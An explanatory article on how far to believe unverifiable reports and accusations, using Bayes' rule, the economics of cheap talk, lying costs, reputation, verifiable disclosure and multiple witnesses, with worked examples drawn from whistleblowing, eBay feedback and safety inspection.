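# Inferring the truth from reports that cannot be verified

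## When is a report you cannot check evidence of anything?

Inference from unverifiable reports is the problem of deciding how far to believe a claim when the only evidence for it is somebody's word. A tax office faces this problem when an informant accuses someone of cheating, a hospital when a nurse complains about a surgeon, and a court when testimony is the only evidence in a case. Economists study it as part of the theory of information and incentives, and they use a rule from statistics for how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion. The problem is hard because the people who know what happened often have their own reasons to speak or keep quiet.

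The reporter is whoever sends the report, such as an employee, a customer or an auditor. The receiver is the outsider who must judge the report and act on it, such as a regulator or a court. The accused is the person or organisation the report is about.

Hard evidence is a document, measurement or other item that the receiver can check and that could not exist if the claim were false. A bank's record of a transfer from a contractor to an inspector is hard evidence that the contractor paid the inspector. An employee's statement that the inspector takes bribes is an unverifiable report, or soft evidence, because the receiver has no proof to check it against.

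Receivers often cannot get the hard evidence they would prefer. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, a theoretical study of how authorities can act on accusations, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) point out that direct measures of corruption are rare even where people strongly suspect it. Often only a few colleagues or subordinates know what a corrupt official does, and he can punish them. So it matters how much evidence an accusation provides without documents.

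### What a report adds to the odds

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Its simplest version uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10%, for example, means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

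A report changes the probability of a claim only through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of the same report if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the general version the "weak likelihood principle", which says that evidence supports a claim if and only if the evidence is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. A reporter's tone, detail or apparent sincerity matters only so far as it changes one of the two probabilities. Hard evidence is the extreme case, since it could not exist if the claim were false. The bottom of the fraction is then zero, and the claim becomes certain whatever the odds were before.

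Suppose one firm in ten breaks a safety rule, and staff report 30% of the violators and 3% of the innocent firms. Some staff at innocent firms misread what they see, and others bear a grudge. The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 3%, or 10, so a report raises the odds that a firm broke the rule from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. Counting firms gives the same answer. Among 1,000 firms, staff report 30 of the 100 violators and 27 of the 900 innocent firms, so 30 of the 57 reported firms broke the rule.

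The absence of a report is also evidence. Staff report nothing at 70% of the violators and 97% of the innocent firms, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.72, and the probability of a violation falls from 10% to about 7%. The drop is small because most violators are not reported either.

The weight of an accusation depends on how much more often staff report violators than innocent firms, not on how often they report overall. If staff reported only 3% of violators and 0.3% of innocent firms, the ratio would still be 10 and a report would still raise the probability of a violation to 53%, though silence would then be almost no evidence either way. The probability also depends on the starting odds. If only one firm in a hundred broke the rule, the same report would raise the probability to only about 9%.

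If the violators threaten their staff and the reporting rate for violators falls from 30% to 3%, the same as for innocent firms, staff will report 3 of the 100 violators and 27 of the 900 innocent firms. One in ten of the reported firms is guilty, the same proportion as among unreported firms, so the receiver learns nothing about a firm's guilt from whether it was reported. She could easily mistake the change for good news, because reports have fallen from 57 to 30, even though the number of violations is the same.

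### Reporters respond to what the receiver will do

Doctors use this arithmetic to read diagnostic tests, where the likelihood ratio for a positive result is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. A laboratory can measure both rates on patients whose condition it already knows, but a regulator seldom knows independently which firms are guilty. Worse, staff consider what will happen next when they decide whether to report, whereas a doctor's plans for a test result do not affect the blood sample.

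In game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices, a strategy is a plan for what someone will do in each situation that may arise. An employee's strategy might be to report the firm if it breaks the rule and otherwise keep quiet. A regulator's might be to investigate every firm that staff accuse, and no others.

Suppose the regulator adopts that strategy. An investigation now proves to the firm that somebody talked. Violators threaten their staff, who stop reporting them, and accusations are no longer informative. A regulator who notices this has no reason to keep treating accused firms differently. But once she stops, the threats lose their purpose, staff may start to speak again, and accusations become informative again. In an equilibrium, this cycle stops because nobody gains by changing their own strategy, given what the others do. The 30% and the 3% in the example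 therefore depend on what staff expect from the firm and the regulator, and a new enforcement policy can change both.

Because expectations matter so much, it helps if the receiver can commit to a rule, which in economics means choosing it beforehand and keeping to it even when another choice would later look better. A reputation or an institution can make her commitment believable. In the model of Chassang and Padró i Miquel, the receiver first commits publicly to a rule for when she will investigate. The accused then decides whether to be corrupt and tells the reporter how he will punish her if an investigation follows. He has to make this threat privately because a public one would incriminate him. The reporter, who has seen whether he was corrupt, chooses her message last.

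If the reporter were a machine that always reported the truth, the receiver's best rule would be to investigate every accused party and nobody else, and there would be no corruption. When the reporter can choose what to report, the same rule fails because a corrupt party silences her with a threat and stays corrupt. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the published version of the paper, shows more generally that a receiver who responds too strongly to reports stops them from coming in.

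### Four ways in which reports go wrong

An accusation loses value as evidence when guilty parties receive too few reports or innocent parties receive too many. Several quite different motives can produce either pattern.

A biased reporter has a stake or a leaning that skews her reports in one direction. For example, an employee who dislikes her manager may read every ambiguous ledger as fraud. If she reports 60% of violators and 30% of innocent firms, her accusation raises the probability of a violation only from 10% to 18%. Her silence is slightly stronger evidence of innocence than an ordinary colleague's, because she would have accused the firm on weak grounds. A loyal deputy who hates to accuse anyone is also biased, but his accusation is much stronger evidence than hers. If he reports 5% of violators and 0.1% of innocent firms, his accusation raises the probability from 10% to about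 85%. Bias does limited damage when the receiver knows its direction and size, but she often doesn't.

Intimidated reporters know the truth and would tell it if they felt safe. They may fear being fired, being sued for defamation or, if they are police officers who inform on colleagues, not getting prompt help when in danger. A whole group can also be punished. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite research suggesting that Kenyan communities kept quiet about gross corruption in a World Bank programme for arid lands because they feared losing later projects.

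The accused can also pay for silence. To the receiver, a bribed reporter looks just like an intimidated one, but the accused has to pay the bribe each time the reporter stays silent, whereas he never has to carry out a threat that works. This is partly why Chassang and Padró i Miquel build their main model around retaliation and treat payments as an extension.

Malicious reporters gain when an innocent party comes under investigation. A competitor may want the firm's customers, or a subordinate may want the manager's job. If malice raises reporting on innocent firms from 3% to 10% and everything else stays as in the first example, the probability of a violation after an accusation is 25% instead of 53%. Malice also means that threatening an accuser is not proof of guilt, because in the same model an honest official may need threats to stop a malicious reporter from lying about him. The two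 economists use the phrase "empowering the scoundrels" for the danger that a measure protecting frightened reporters can protect malicious ones just as well.

| Reporters | Share of violators reported | Share of innocent firms reported | Likelihood ratio of a report | Probability of a violation after a report | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% | 7% |
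| Biased towards accusing | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% | 6% |
| Biased against accusing | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 85% | 10% |
| Intimidated or bought | 3% | 3% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Some malicious | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% | 8% |

The receiver sees only the reports, not these percentages. If there are few reports, it may be because few firms break the rule or because violators have frightened or paid their staff to keep quiet. Comparing several witnesses may help her, but with a single reporter she has to judge that person's motives.

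### Silence on eBay

The early rating system of the auction site eBay is a well-documented case. After each sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative and add a line of comment. When a buyer rated a seller, the buyer was the reporter, the seller was the accused, and later customers were the receivers, who could not check whether a parcel had really arrived broken.

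Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined 36,233 sales of items listed in February 1999. Buyers commented on about half of them, and 99.1% of the comments were positive, with 111 negative and 62 neutral. Chassang and Padró i Miquel attribute the scarcity of complaints to unhappy buyers keeping quiet for fear that sellers would complain about them in return, which made the ratings "essentially uninformative".

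In the original study, Resnick and Zeckhauser are more cautious. They describe a "High Courtesy Equilibrium" in which people praise strangers out of good manners and say nothing after a bad experience. They give fear of retaliation as one possible cause, but doubt that many traders understood the game they were playing. Sellers gave far more negative ratings after a buyer's complaint (19.4%) than they did overall (1.2%), but this may not be retaliation, since a parcel lost in the post can annoy both sides. Another comparison seems to be evidence against fear. Once a satisfied seller had posted a positive rating, the buyer could complain without risking a bad rating in return, yet buyers complained in only 0.07% of these cases, against 0.81% where the satisfied seller had held back. Perhaps those buyers felt that they owed a courtesy, or perhaps sellers who rated early were better sellers.

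Later data make retaliation easier to see. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed some 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.884 when the seller rated second and 0.348 when the buyer did. The order should make little difference if the ratings matched only because both sides had been through the same bad sale. When sellers answered a negative rating with one of their own, the median delay was less than a day. *What is the Cost of Venting?* (Li, 2008) also found that fear of retaliation may have been an important reason for buyers' silence, while the time and effort of writing a comment may not have been.

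Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, estimated how much dissatisfaction the silence hid. They studied 51,062 auctions of rare coins from 2002, in which 99% of buyers' ratings were again positive. They counted how often each side praised, complained or said nothing, and in what order, then inferred the experiences most likely to have produced that pattern. They estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. In its basic form, the method assumes that traders who post a rating do not misstate their experience, so the exact figures deserve some caution. An ordinary customer could not have made this estimate, because eBay did not publish how many of a seller's past buyers had stayed silent.

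Still, "essentially uninformative" seems too strong, because Resnick and Zeckhauser found that past ratings did predict trouble to some extent. Their statistical model gives a newcomer a 1.91% chance of a problematic sale and a seller with 100 positive ratings a 0.18% chance. Adding three negative ratings to those 100 positive ones almost triples the estimated risk, to 0.53%. As the likelihood ratio implies, a compliment that nearly every seller receives is weak evidence, while a rare complaint can be strong evidence. However, a sale counts as problematic only if the buyer complained, so these estimates leave out bad sales that buyers kept quiet about.

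In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, to end the retaliation. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found that the change improved the overall quality of the marketplace.

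## When can the word of an interested party be believed?

A receiver who knows that a reporter exaggerates can discount what he says, but a reporter who expects the discount can exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out the resulting equilibrium in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Most later work on cheap talk, which economists define as messages that cost nothing to send, are not binding and cannot be verified, starts from their paper.

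### Why only rough claims survive

Suppose a union's safety representative knows how dangerous a factory is, and an inspector has to decide how strictly to act. The danger, which economists call the state, is a number between 0 and 1. Before the inspector hears anything, she thinks every value is equally likely. She wants the strictness of her action to match the danger, and her loss is the square of the gap between them. The representative wants the strictness to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, his bias. If b is 0.05 and the danger is 0.40, he wants a strictness of 0.45. Both know b.

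The inspector and the representative mostly agree, since both want more strictness when the factory is more dangerous, but he cannot convey the exact danger to her. If she believed any number he gave, he would say 0.45 when the truth was 0.40. If she subtracted 0.05 from every claim, he would add 0.10 instead. More generally, if she could infer the exact danger from each message, he could always get the action he wanted by sending the message for a slightly higher danger.

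Rough claims can be credible because exaggerating means moving up a whole category. If he can say only "low", "medium" or "high", the inspector learns which range the danger falls in, and her best action is the midpoint of that range. Three equal ranges would not work. Their midpoints are 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. When the danger is 0.30, he wants an action of 0.35, which is closer to 0.50 than to 0.17, so he would say "medium" when the truth was "low".

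The boundary between two categories therefore has to be the point where he does not care which of them he names. Call three neighbouring cut-offs t0, t1 and t2. At a danger of t1, his preferred action t1 + b must lie exactly halfway between the two midpoints:

t1 + b = ½ × [(t0 + t1)/2 + (t1 + t2)/2]

Rearranging gives

t2 − t1 = (t1 − t0) + 4b

so each category must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.05 the difference is 0.2. If the lowest category has width w, three categories fill the scale when w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, which gives w = 0.133 and cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth category would not fit, because the extra widths alone (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) would exceed the whole scale.

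The inspector now responds to "low" with 0.07, to "medium" with 0.30 and to "high" with 0.73. When the danger is 0.10, the representative would like a response of 0.15. He truthfully says "low" because the response of 0.07 is 0.08 too lenient for him, while saying "medium" would get him 0.30, which is 0.15 too strict.

The categories are narrowest at the bottom of the scale, so a man who always wants more strictness tells us most when he says that the danger is low. Similarly, an accusation from a loyal deputy is stronger evidence than one from an employee with a grudge.

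An equilibrium can have N categories only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the inspector's average squared error.

| Representative's bias b | Most categories possible | Cut-offs | Inspector's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
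| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

Even a small bias can cause a much larger error. With a bias of 0.05, the inspector's typical error is 0.13. She would do better to let the representative choose the action himself, since her error would then be only 0.05. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, notes that Dessein proved in 2002 that delegating is better in this example for every bias at which cheap talk is of any use. Delegating is not always an option, however, since a court can hardly let the accuser decide the verdict.

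The representative's bias hurts him too. The inspector's actions are right on average, so he doesn't get the extra strictness he wants, and her errors add to his loss. His average squared loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if he could commit to telling the exact truth. A biased reporter may therefore welcome a rule that makes it harder for him to lie.

The result does not depend on squares and uniform probabilities. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, a reporter in equilibrium reveals in effect only which interval the state lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still stands.

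### The babbling equilibrium

There is always another equilibrium, in which the inspector ignores everything the representative says. He may then as well talk at random, which makes her right to ignore him. Economists call this a "babbling" equilibrium. It exists even when b is zero and the two want exactly the same thing, so shared interests do not guarantee communication.

Once the bias reaches 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium. Below 0.25, there are usually several equilibria. With b = 0.05, the pair could also settle on two categories with a cut-off at 0.40, or on babbling. A regulator whose predecessors never acted on complaints could plausibly get stuck in the babbling equilibrium, with staff who see no point in choosing their words carefully.

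Two extreme cases matter for accusations. In the first, the reporter loses exactly what the receiver gains, and every equilibrium leaves both no better off than babbling would, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. In the second, the reporter's wishes don't depend on the truth. A rival who wants the factory closed whether or not it is dangerous, for example, will always send whichever message makes closure most likely. An informative equilibrium may still exist, according to the slides, but only if he is indifferent between all the messages he ever sends. The receiver would then have little reason to trust him, because he would have no reason to pick the true message.

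### When lying has a cost

Real reporters usually have some reason not to lie. Kartik lists several: a random audit may expose the lie and bring a penalty, falsifying accounts takes time and money, and many people dislike lying. Eilat and Neeman (2023) cite a 2019 survey of the many experiments that document this dislike.

Kartik keeps Crawford and Sobel's model but adds a penalty for misreporting, which in his main example is k times the square of the distance between the reporter's claim and the truth. Suppose k = 0.25, so that overstating the danger by 0.2 hurts the representative as much as an action that misses his ideal by 0.1. If his bias is again 0.05, Kartik's formulas imply that the inspector can work out the exact danger whenever it is below about 0.80. Her typical error falls from 0.13 under cheap talk to about 0.03.

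The representative still exaggerates. When the danger is 0.50, he claims about 0.69, and the inspector, who expects this, corrects the claim to 0.50. He suffers for the lie and fools nobody, but he cannot stop, because she would take an honest claim of 0.50 as the usual exaggeration of a danger of 0.32. Eilat and Neeman make a related point when they distinguish lying from deception. Deception arguably depends on what the receiver expects, because a speaker cannot deceive a receiver who does not believe him.

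No claim can exceed 1, so every representative who sees a danger above about 0.80 claims exactly 1. The inspector cannot tell these representatives apart and can only act on the average danger they see, about 0.90. Kartik shows that some of this bunching remains however large the lying cost k is, though it shrinks as k grows. In this example, lying costs also let some information through up to a bias of 0.25 + k, whereas cheap talk conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25.

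Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations of a company's shares when their brokerage has an underwriting relationship with it. The more their pay depends on accuracy, the higher their cost of lying. He also shows that credulous readers have an effect similar to a cost of lying, because an exaggeration taken at face value can push a reader further than even the writer wants. The credulous readers are worse off, since they don't discount the exaggeration. Kartik notes that subjects in experiments often reveal more than the theory of cheap talk predicts, as one would expect if they have a cost of lying.

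How much a deterrent to lying helps with accusations depends on its source. A fine for false statements deters lying only if someone may later show that the statement was false, so it is weakest for claims that nobody will ever be able to check. A dislike of lying works even without checking, but the receiver can seldom tell how strong it is in a given reporter, and malicious reporters presumably have less of it than most.

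### Reputation can help or silence

A reporter who expects to report again has a further reason to be accurate. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they do not know. In these models, a person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and even someone with selfish motives can benefit from doing this. In some situations, however, he benefits from exploiting the reputation he has built.

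That possibility limits what a good record can prove. Suppose a detective thinks an informant is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and he gives her ten accurate tips about petty thefts. If an enemy would lie about one petty theft in five, he would give ten accurate tips only 11% of the time. A friend would always give accurate tips, so the likelihood ratio is about 9, and the probability that the informant is a friend rises from 50% to 90%. But an enemy who wants to be believed later, in a murder case, would tell the truth about every petty theft. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the tips would not help the detective tell whether he is a friend. A good record is most convincing when it includes cases in which the informant could have gained by lying.

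Concern for reputation can also make an honest person lie. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considered an adviser who wants exactly what the receiver wants, but whom the receiver suspects of bias. Suppose half of all safety officers dislike a certain contractor and always accuse him, while the fair half accuse him only when he breaks the rules, which he does one time in ten. If an officer accuses him, the probability that she is fair drops from 50% to 9%. If she says nothing, the receiver concludes that she is fair. Even proof that the contractor broke the rules would not clear her of suspicion, because a biased officer would also have accused him.

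So a fair officer who wants the receiver to believe her next time may let the contractor off. If all fair officers do this, only the prejudiced ones accuse him. They do so whether or not he broke the rules, so the receiver learns nothing about his conduct from an accusation. Morris found that when the adviser cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information. This can happen even when she values her reputation only for the influence it will give her later, as she does in a repeated version of the game.

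Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that in some circumstances unbiased experts take a "politically incorrect" stance, rather than the safe one, for the sake of their reputation. A receiver who knows only that a reporter cares about her image therefore cannot tell which way the report leans.

### Paying to be believed

A reporter may try to show that she means what she says by giving something up, for example by resigning in protest or spending her savings on a lawyer. Economic models of such costly signals often include "burned money", a payment that benefits nobody and costs the sender the same whether her claim is true or false. A fine for lying, by contrast, falls only on liars.

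A reporter can still convey the truth by burning money. Kartik describes a result by Austen-Smith and Banks (2000), who added burned money to cheap talk and found that the reporter can reveal everything if he can burn enough. In the factory example, the safety representative could prove a danger of t by burning 2bt, measured on the same scale as his losses. This works because strictness is worth more to him when the factory is more dangerous. When the danger is low, the extra strictness he would gain by exaggerating is not worth the extra money he would have to burn.

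The price is high, though. With a bias of 0.05, the reporter would burn 0.05 on average, while he loses only about 0.018 in all if he talks roughly, using three categories. Burning money would help the inspector but leave the reporter worse off, so he may well prefer to stay vague. Merely having the option to burn a little money may still help. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik studies what happens as the most that the reporter can burn approaches zero. Under a strict test of which equilibria are plausible, and a standard technical condition, only the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium remains. This is one argument for expecting people to get beyond babbling.

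A payment is evidence for a claim only if the reporter would be less willing to pay if the claim were false. A rival who wants a factory closed whether or not it is dangerous would pay the same sum either way, so his payment shows only how badly he wants it closed. If he is rich, he may outspend an honest employee.

A payment that screens out every liar shows only that the reporter is sincere. In the earlier example, one firm in ten breaks a safety rule, and staff report 30% of violators and 3% of innocent firms. Suppose that 2 of those 3 percentage points come from grudges and 1 from honest mistakes. If complaining is made costly enough to deter everyone with a grudge but nobody else, the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 30, and the probability of a violation after a complaint rises from 53% to 77%. Raising the cost further cannot improve on this unless it makes people check their facts,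 because someone who is sincerely wrong is as willing to pay as someone who is right. A higher cost will, however, start to deter honest reporters. If it halves reporting by both the accurate and the mistaken, each complaint is as strong evidence as before, but the regulator hears about only 15% of violators.

### Claims that the receiver can check

The situation is different when the reporter can prove what he says. Suppose the factory's manager has the result of a safety audit, a score between 0 and 1, and wants the inspector to believe the score is as high as possible. He can withhold the audit but cannot forge it.

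If the inspector knew nothing about the motives of managers, she might assume that a factory that shows no audit has an average score of 0.50. Every manager with a score above 0.50 would then produce his audit. The undisclosed scores would then all be below 0.50, with an average of 0.25, so managers with scores between 0.25 and 0.50 would want to produce their audits too. The same reasoning applies at 0.125 and so on down, until only the worst factory has nothing to gain by disclosure. Economists call this unravelling. In equilibrium the inspector assumes that a silent manager has the worst possible score, and that a manager who makes a vague claim has the lowest score consistent with it. A manager who proves only that his score lies between 0.40 and 0.90 therefore gets credit for 0.40.

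Kartik traces this approach to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom, and stresses how sharply it differs from cheap talk. When a reporter always wants the receiver to think as well of him as possible, checkable claims reveal everything, while cheap talk conveys nothing, even though the conflict of interest is the same. An inspector may therefore gain more by requiring managers to keep checkable records than by finding friendlier managers.

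Unravelling depends on several conditions, and the first is that the receiver knows the evidence exists. Suppose half of all factories have never had an audit, their true safety is average, and they cannot prove that they were not audited. A manager with a bad audit can then hide among them. Managers with scores above about 0.41 disclose them, and those with lower scores stay silent and are treated as if they had scored about 0.41. A rule that every factory must have an audit would restore full unravelling, even if managers did not have to disclose the results.

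Disclosure must also do the manager little harm. If showing the inspector the audit hurts the manager as much as a 0.1 drop in the inspector's estimate of his score, perhaps because the audit contains trade secrets, then managers with scores below 0.20 will keep quiet. The inspector assumes that silent managers score 0.10 on average, so a manager at 0.20 gains 0.10 by disclosing, just enough to offset the harm.

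The receiver has to notice silence and assume it hides the worst news. eBay's customers could not do this when unhappy buyers stayed silent, because the site did not show how many buyers had said nothing. The receiver also has to know which way the reporter wants to push her, or she cannot tell what the worst news would be. If the manager sometimes wants to look dangerous, say to win a grant for repairs, silence could hide either a good score or a bad one. Each manager must also be able to prove his score. Kartik points out that the general argument needs both this ability and enough structure in the two sides' preferences.

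These conditions fit a firm reporting on itself much better than an employee reporting on her boss. An employee often has no document to show, and she may stay silent out of fear. Treating her silence as evidence against the boss could be unfair to him, but treating it as evidence in his favor could give him what he wanted when he threatened her.

### Asking several interested reporters

A receiver who cannot find a neutral reporter may be able to find two biased ones with opposing interests. Milgrom and Roberts studied this in 1986 for claims that the parties can prove. If every fact that matters helps one side or the other, the side it helps will produce it. Competition between the two sides can therefore let a judge learn the truth even if she cannot draw the right conclusions from a party's silence.

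The gain is smaller when producing evidence is expensive. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, parties weigh the cost of each report against its effect on the decision and typically never reveal everything. The receiver may even do better by barring one of them from reporting. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* also identifies settings in which adding senders makes each one reveal less, which can leave the receiver worse off. For example, this might happen if two witnesses each hope that the other will go to the trouble of testifying.

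When reports cannot be verified, the direction of the experts' biases matters. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a receiver who consults two experts, the second of whom hears what the first has said. In this basic version, the receiver never learns the whole truth. Consulting both experts always helps her if they lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean the same way. When they lean in opposite directions, an extended debate in which they can rebut each other may bring out the whole truth.

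The factory example suggests why the order of speaking matters. Suppose two safety representatives both know the exact danger, both want 0.05 more strictness than the inspector does, and report to her separately at the same moment. She announces that she will act on the lower of the two numbers. If one of them tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because his higher number has no effect, and he would only hurt himself by understating. Honesty is then an equilibrium, despite their bias. But if the second representative hears the first, the first can say 0.45 when the danger is 0.40. The second likes 0.45 as well, so he repeats it. A factory manager who wanted less strictness would have contradicted the exaggeration, and this is why an opponent is worth more to the inspector than a second friend of the union. (The rule of the lower number also assumes that neither man makes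 mistakes. If they do, it will be too lenient on average.)

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that a receiver has a much better chance of learning the truth when he has more than one thing to decide. If he also has more than one reporter, full revelation is possible except in special cases, however large the conflict of interest. He can get it by asking each reporter only about the matter on which that reporter has no reason to mislead him.

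Suppose a hospital director must decide how much to spend on staff and how much on equipment for a ward. The head nurse wants 0.3 more than the director for each. The accountant wants 0.3 less for staff and 0.3 more for equipment. In the simple model above, biases this large would prevent either of them from saying anything useful about a single budget. But the nurse has no bias about the difference between the two budgets, since she wants the same increase in each. The accountant has no bias about their total, since he only wants to move money from one to the other. So the director asks the nurse for the difference and the accountant for the total, and works out both budgets from their answers.

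Suppose the true need is 0.50 for staff and 0.40 for equipment, but the nurse would like 0.80 and 0.70. If the accountant gives the correct total of 0.90 and she gives the correct difference of 0.10, each budget falls 0.3 short of her wishes, and her squared loss is 0.18. If she claims a difference of 0.20, the director spends 0.55 and 0.35, and her loss rises to 0.185. Understating the difference by as much would be just as bad for her. This comparison depends on the direction of her bias, not its size. An earlier version, Battaglini's 1999 working paper, treats this case of squared losses and simultaneous reports. Here the method fails only if the two biases lie along the same line, for example if the accountant wanted less of everything in equal measure. Both reporters would then be unbiased about the difference, but neither could be relied on for the total.

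This works only if the director knows the direction of each reporter's bias and both reporters know the truth. A regulator may know which way a trade union and an employers' federation are biased, but she is less likely to know this about two anonymous employees.

### Why collusion undoes these results

In all these schemes, each reporter is honest because he assumes the other will be honest too. If the reporters can agree on their answers beforehand, they lose this reason for honesty. The two safety representatives who report to the inspector separately could agree to say 0.45 whenever the danger is 0.40. Neither would want to break the agreement, since lowering his number would only bring a more lenient action than he wants. Once the inspector suspects this, she is in effect dealing with a single biased reporter, and she can again learn only the rough category of the danger.

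The nurse and the accountant can also both gain from a joint lie, because both want more equipment. If the accountant overstates the total by 0.3 and the nurse understates the difference by 0.3, staff spending is unchanged and equipment spending rises by 0.3. Each one's squared loss falls from 0.18 to 0.09. More generally, two reporters with squared losses and two budgets to influence have some joint lie that benefits both unless their biases point in exactly opposite directions, and Battaglini's method does not work in that case anyway. The nurse and the accountant's agreement is harder to keep than the two representatives' because, if the accountant overstates the total as agreed, the nurse does better still by reporting the true difference. They therefore need to trust each other or see each other's reports.

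No lie benefits two reporters with opposite biases, but one may be able to pay the other to lie. Suppose the factory's manager wants 0.2 less strictness than the inspector, and the representative wants 0.1 more. If both understate the danger by 0.05, the manager's squared loss falls by 0.0175 and the representative's rises by 0.0125, so the manager can compensate him and still come out ahead. If their biases were equally strong, the manager would gain less than the representative lost, and no such deal would be worthwhile. An opponent is therefore a reliable check on the accused only if he cares about the outcome roughly as much as the accused does. Schemes that pay reporters by comparing their answers face the same danger.

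Checkable claims give some protection against collusion because the parties cannot invent documents, but they can still agree to withhold real ones. For example, two firms that settle a lawsuit privately may both prefer that the court never see their files.

Questioning reporters separately is the obvious remedy, but it prevents honest reporters from conferring, which can be useful when they worry about looking incompetent. Suppose the receiver thinks there is only a 5% chance that a surgeon was negligent, and an expert whose judgement is right 80% of the time concludes that he was. Given the low starting odds, the expert knows that the probability of negligence is still only 17%, so if she wants to avoid being wrong, she will say what the receiver already believes. If three such experts confer and find that they all reached the same conclusion, they can be 77% sure of negligence and may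 dare to report it.

Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2023), in *Independent versus Collective Expertise*, analysed experts with concerns of this kind. Letting the experts share their information before advising made their advice more informative when there was little initial doubt about the answer, and Catonini and colleagues argue that this advantage grows with the number of experts. When the question was more open at the start, the receiver learned more from experts who had not spoken to one another.

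## Can reports be checked against one another?

A receiver who cannot verify a report directly can still compare it with other reports. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis defended this approach with the example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). Each witness's report may be weak evidence on its own. But there are so many false stories a witness could tell that two witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one by chance, so the best explanation of their agreement is that the story is true.

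### A hundred suspects

Suppose a theft has 100 equally likely suspects, one of whom is guilty. Each witness has a 10% chance of knowing the culprit, in which case she names him. Otherwise she picks one of the 100 at random. She therefore names the culprit with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and any particular innocent suspect with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The likelihood ratio is 0.109 / 0.009, or about 12, so each witness who names the same man multiplies the odds that he is guilty by about 12.

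| Witnesses who name the same suspect | Odds that he is guilty | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.12 to 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 217 to 1 | 99.5% |

A witness in this example is wrong 89% of the time, but three who name the same person are almost certainly right. Witnesses seldom agree, however. Of 10,000 pairs of witnesses, about 199 would name the same person, and 119 of those pairs would name the culprit.

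Agreement is much weaker evidence when there are few wrong answers to choose from. With only two suspects, the same witnesses would raise the probability from 50% to 55%, then 60%, then 65%. An investigator therefore learns more by asking "Who took the money?" than by asking "Did Smith take it?" The investigator learns even more if the witnesses also agree on details they were very unlikely to guess, such as the sum or the day.

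The figures also assume that ignorant witnesses spread their guesses evenly. Suppose instead that one suspect is notorious, and that half of the ignorant witnesses name him while the other half still guess at random. An accusation against him then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and three independent accusations raise the probability of his guilt from 1% to about 2%.

### What independence means

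The receiver can multiply likelihood ratios in this way only if the witnesses are independent. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) defines reports as independent if each is directly influenced only by the fact it is about. Once the receiver knows whether Smith is guilty, hearing what one witness said should not change her expectation of what another will say. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Before she knows, one report should change what she expects from the other, because both witnesses may have seen the same man.

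*Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) describes two ways that checking reports against one another can fail. In its murder case, one source says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that he used a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The three may have met and made the story up together. Or all three may have seen only the jacket, and two of them reported what they inferred from it. In that case nobody lied or conspired, but the receiver has only one observation.

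If the second and third witnesses in the theft just repeat the first, the probability of guilt stays at 11%. Olsson credits the philosopher Alvin Goldman with the general proof that witnesses who copy add nothing. Olsson also suggests that a slight influence of one witness on another should make their agreement weaker evidence, but not worthless. That is true here, but the loss is surprisingly large. If there is a 10% chance that the second witness copied the first, the probability of guilt after two matching reports is 18%, compared with 60% if copying is impossible. Even a 1% chance of copying lowers it to 43%. The loss is so large because independent witnesses rarely agree, so when two reports match, even a small chance of copying is a serious alternative explanation.

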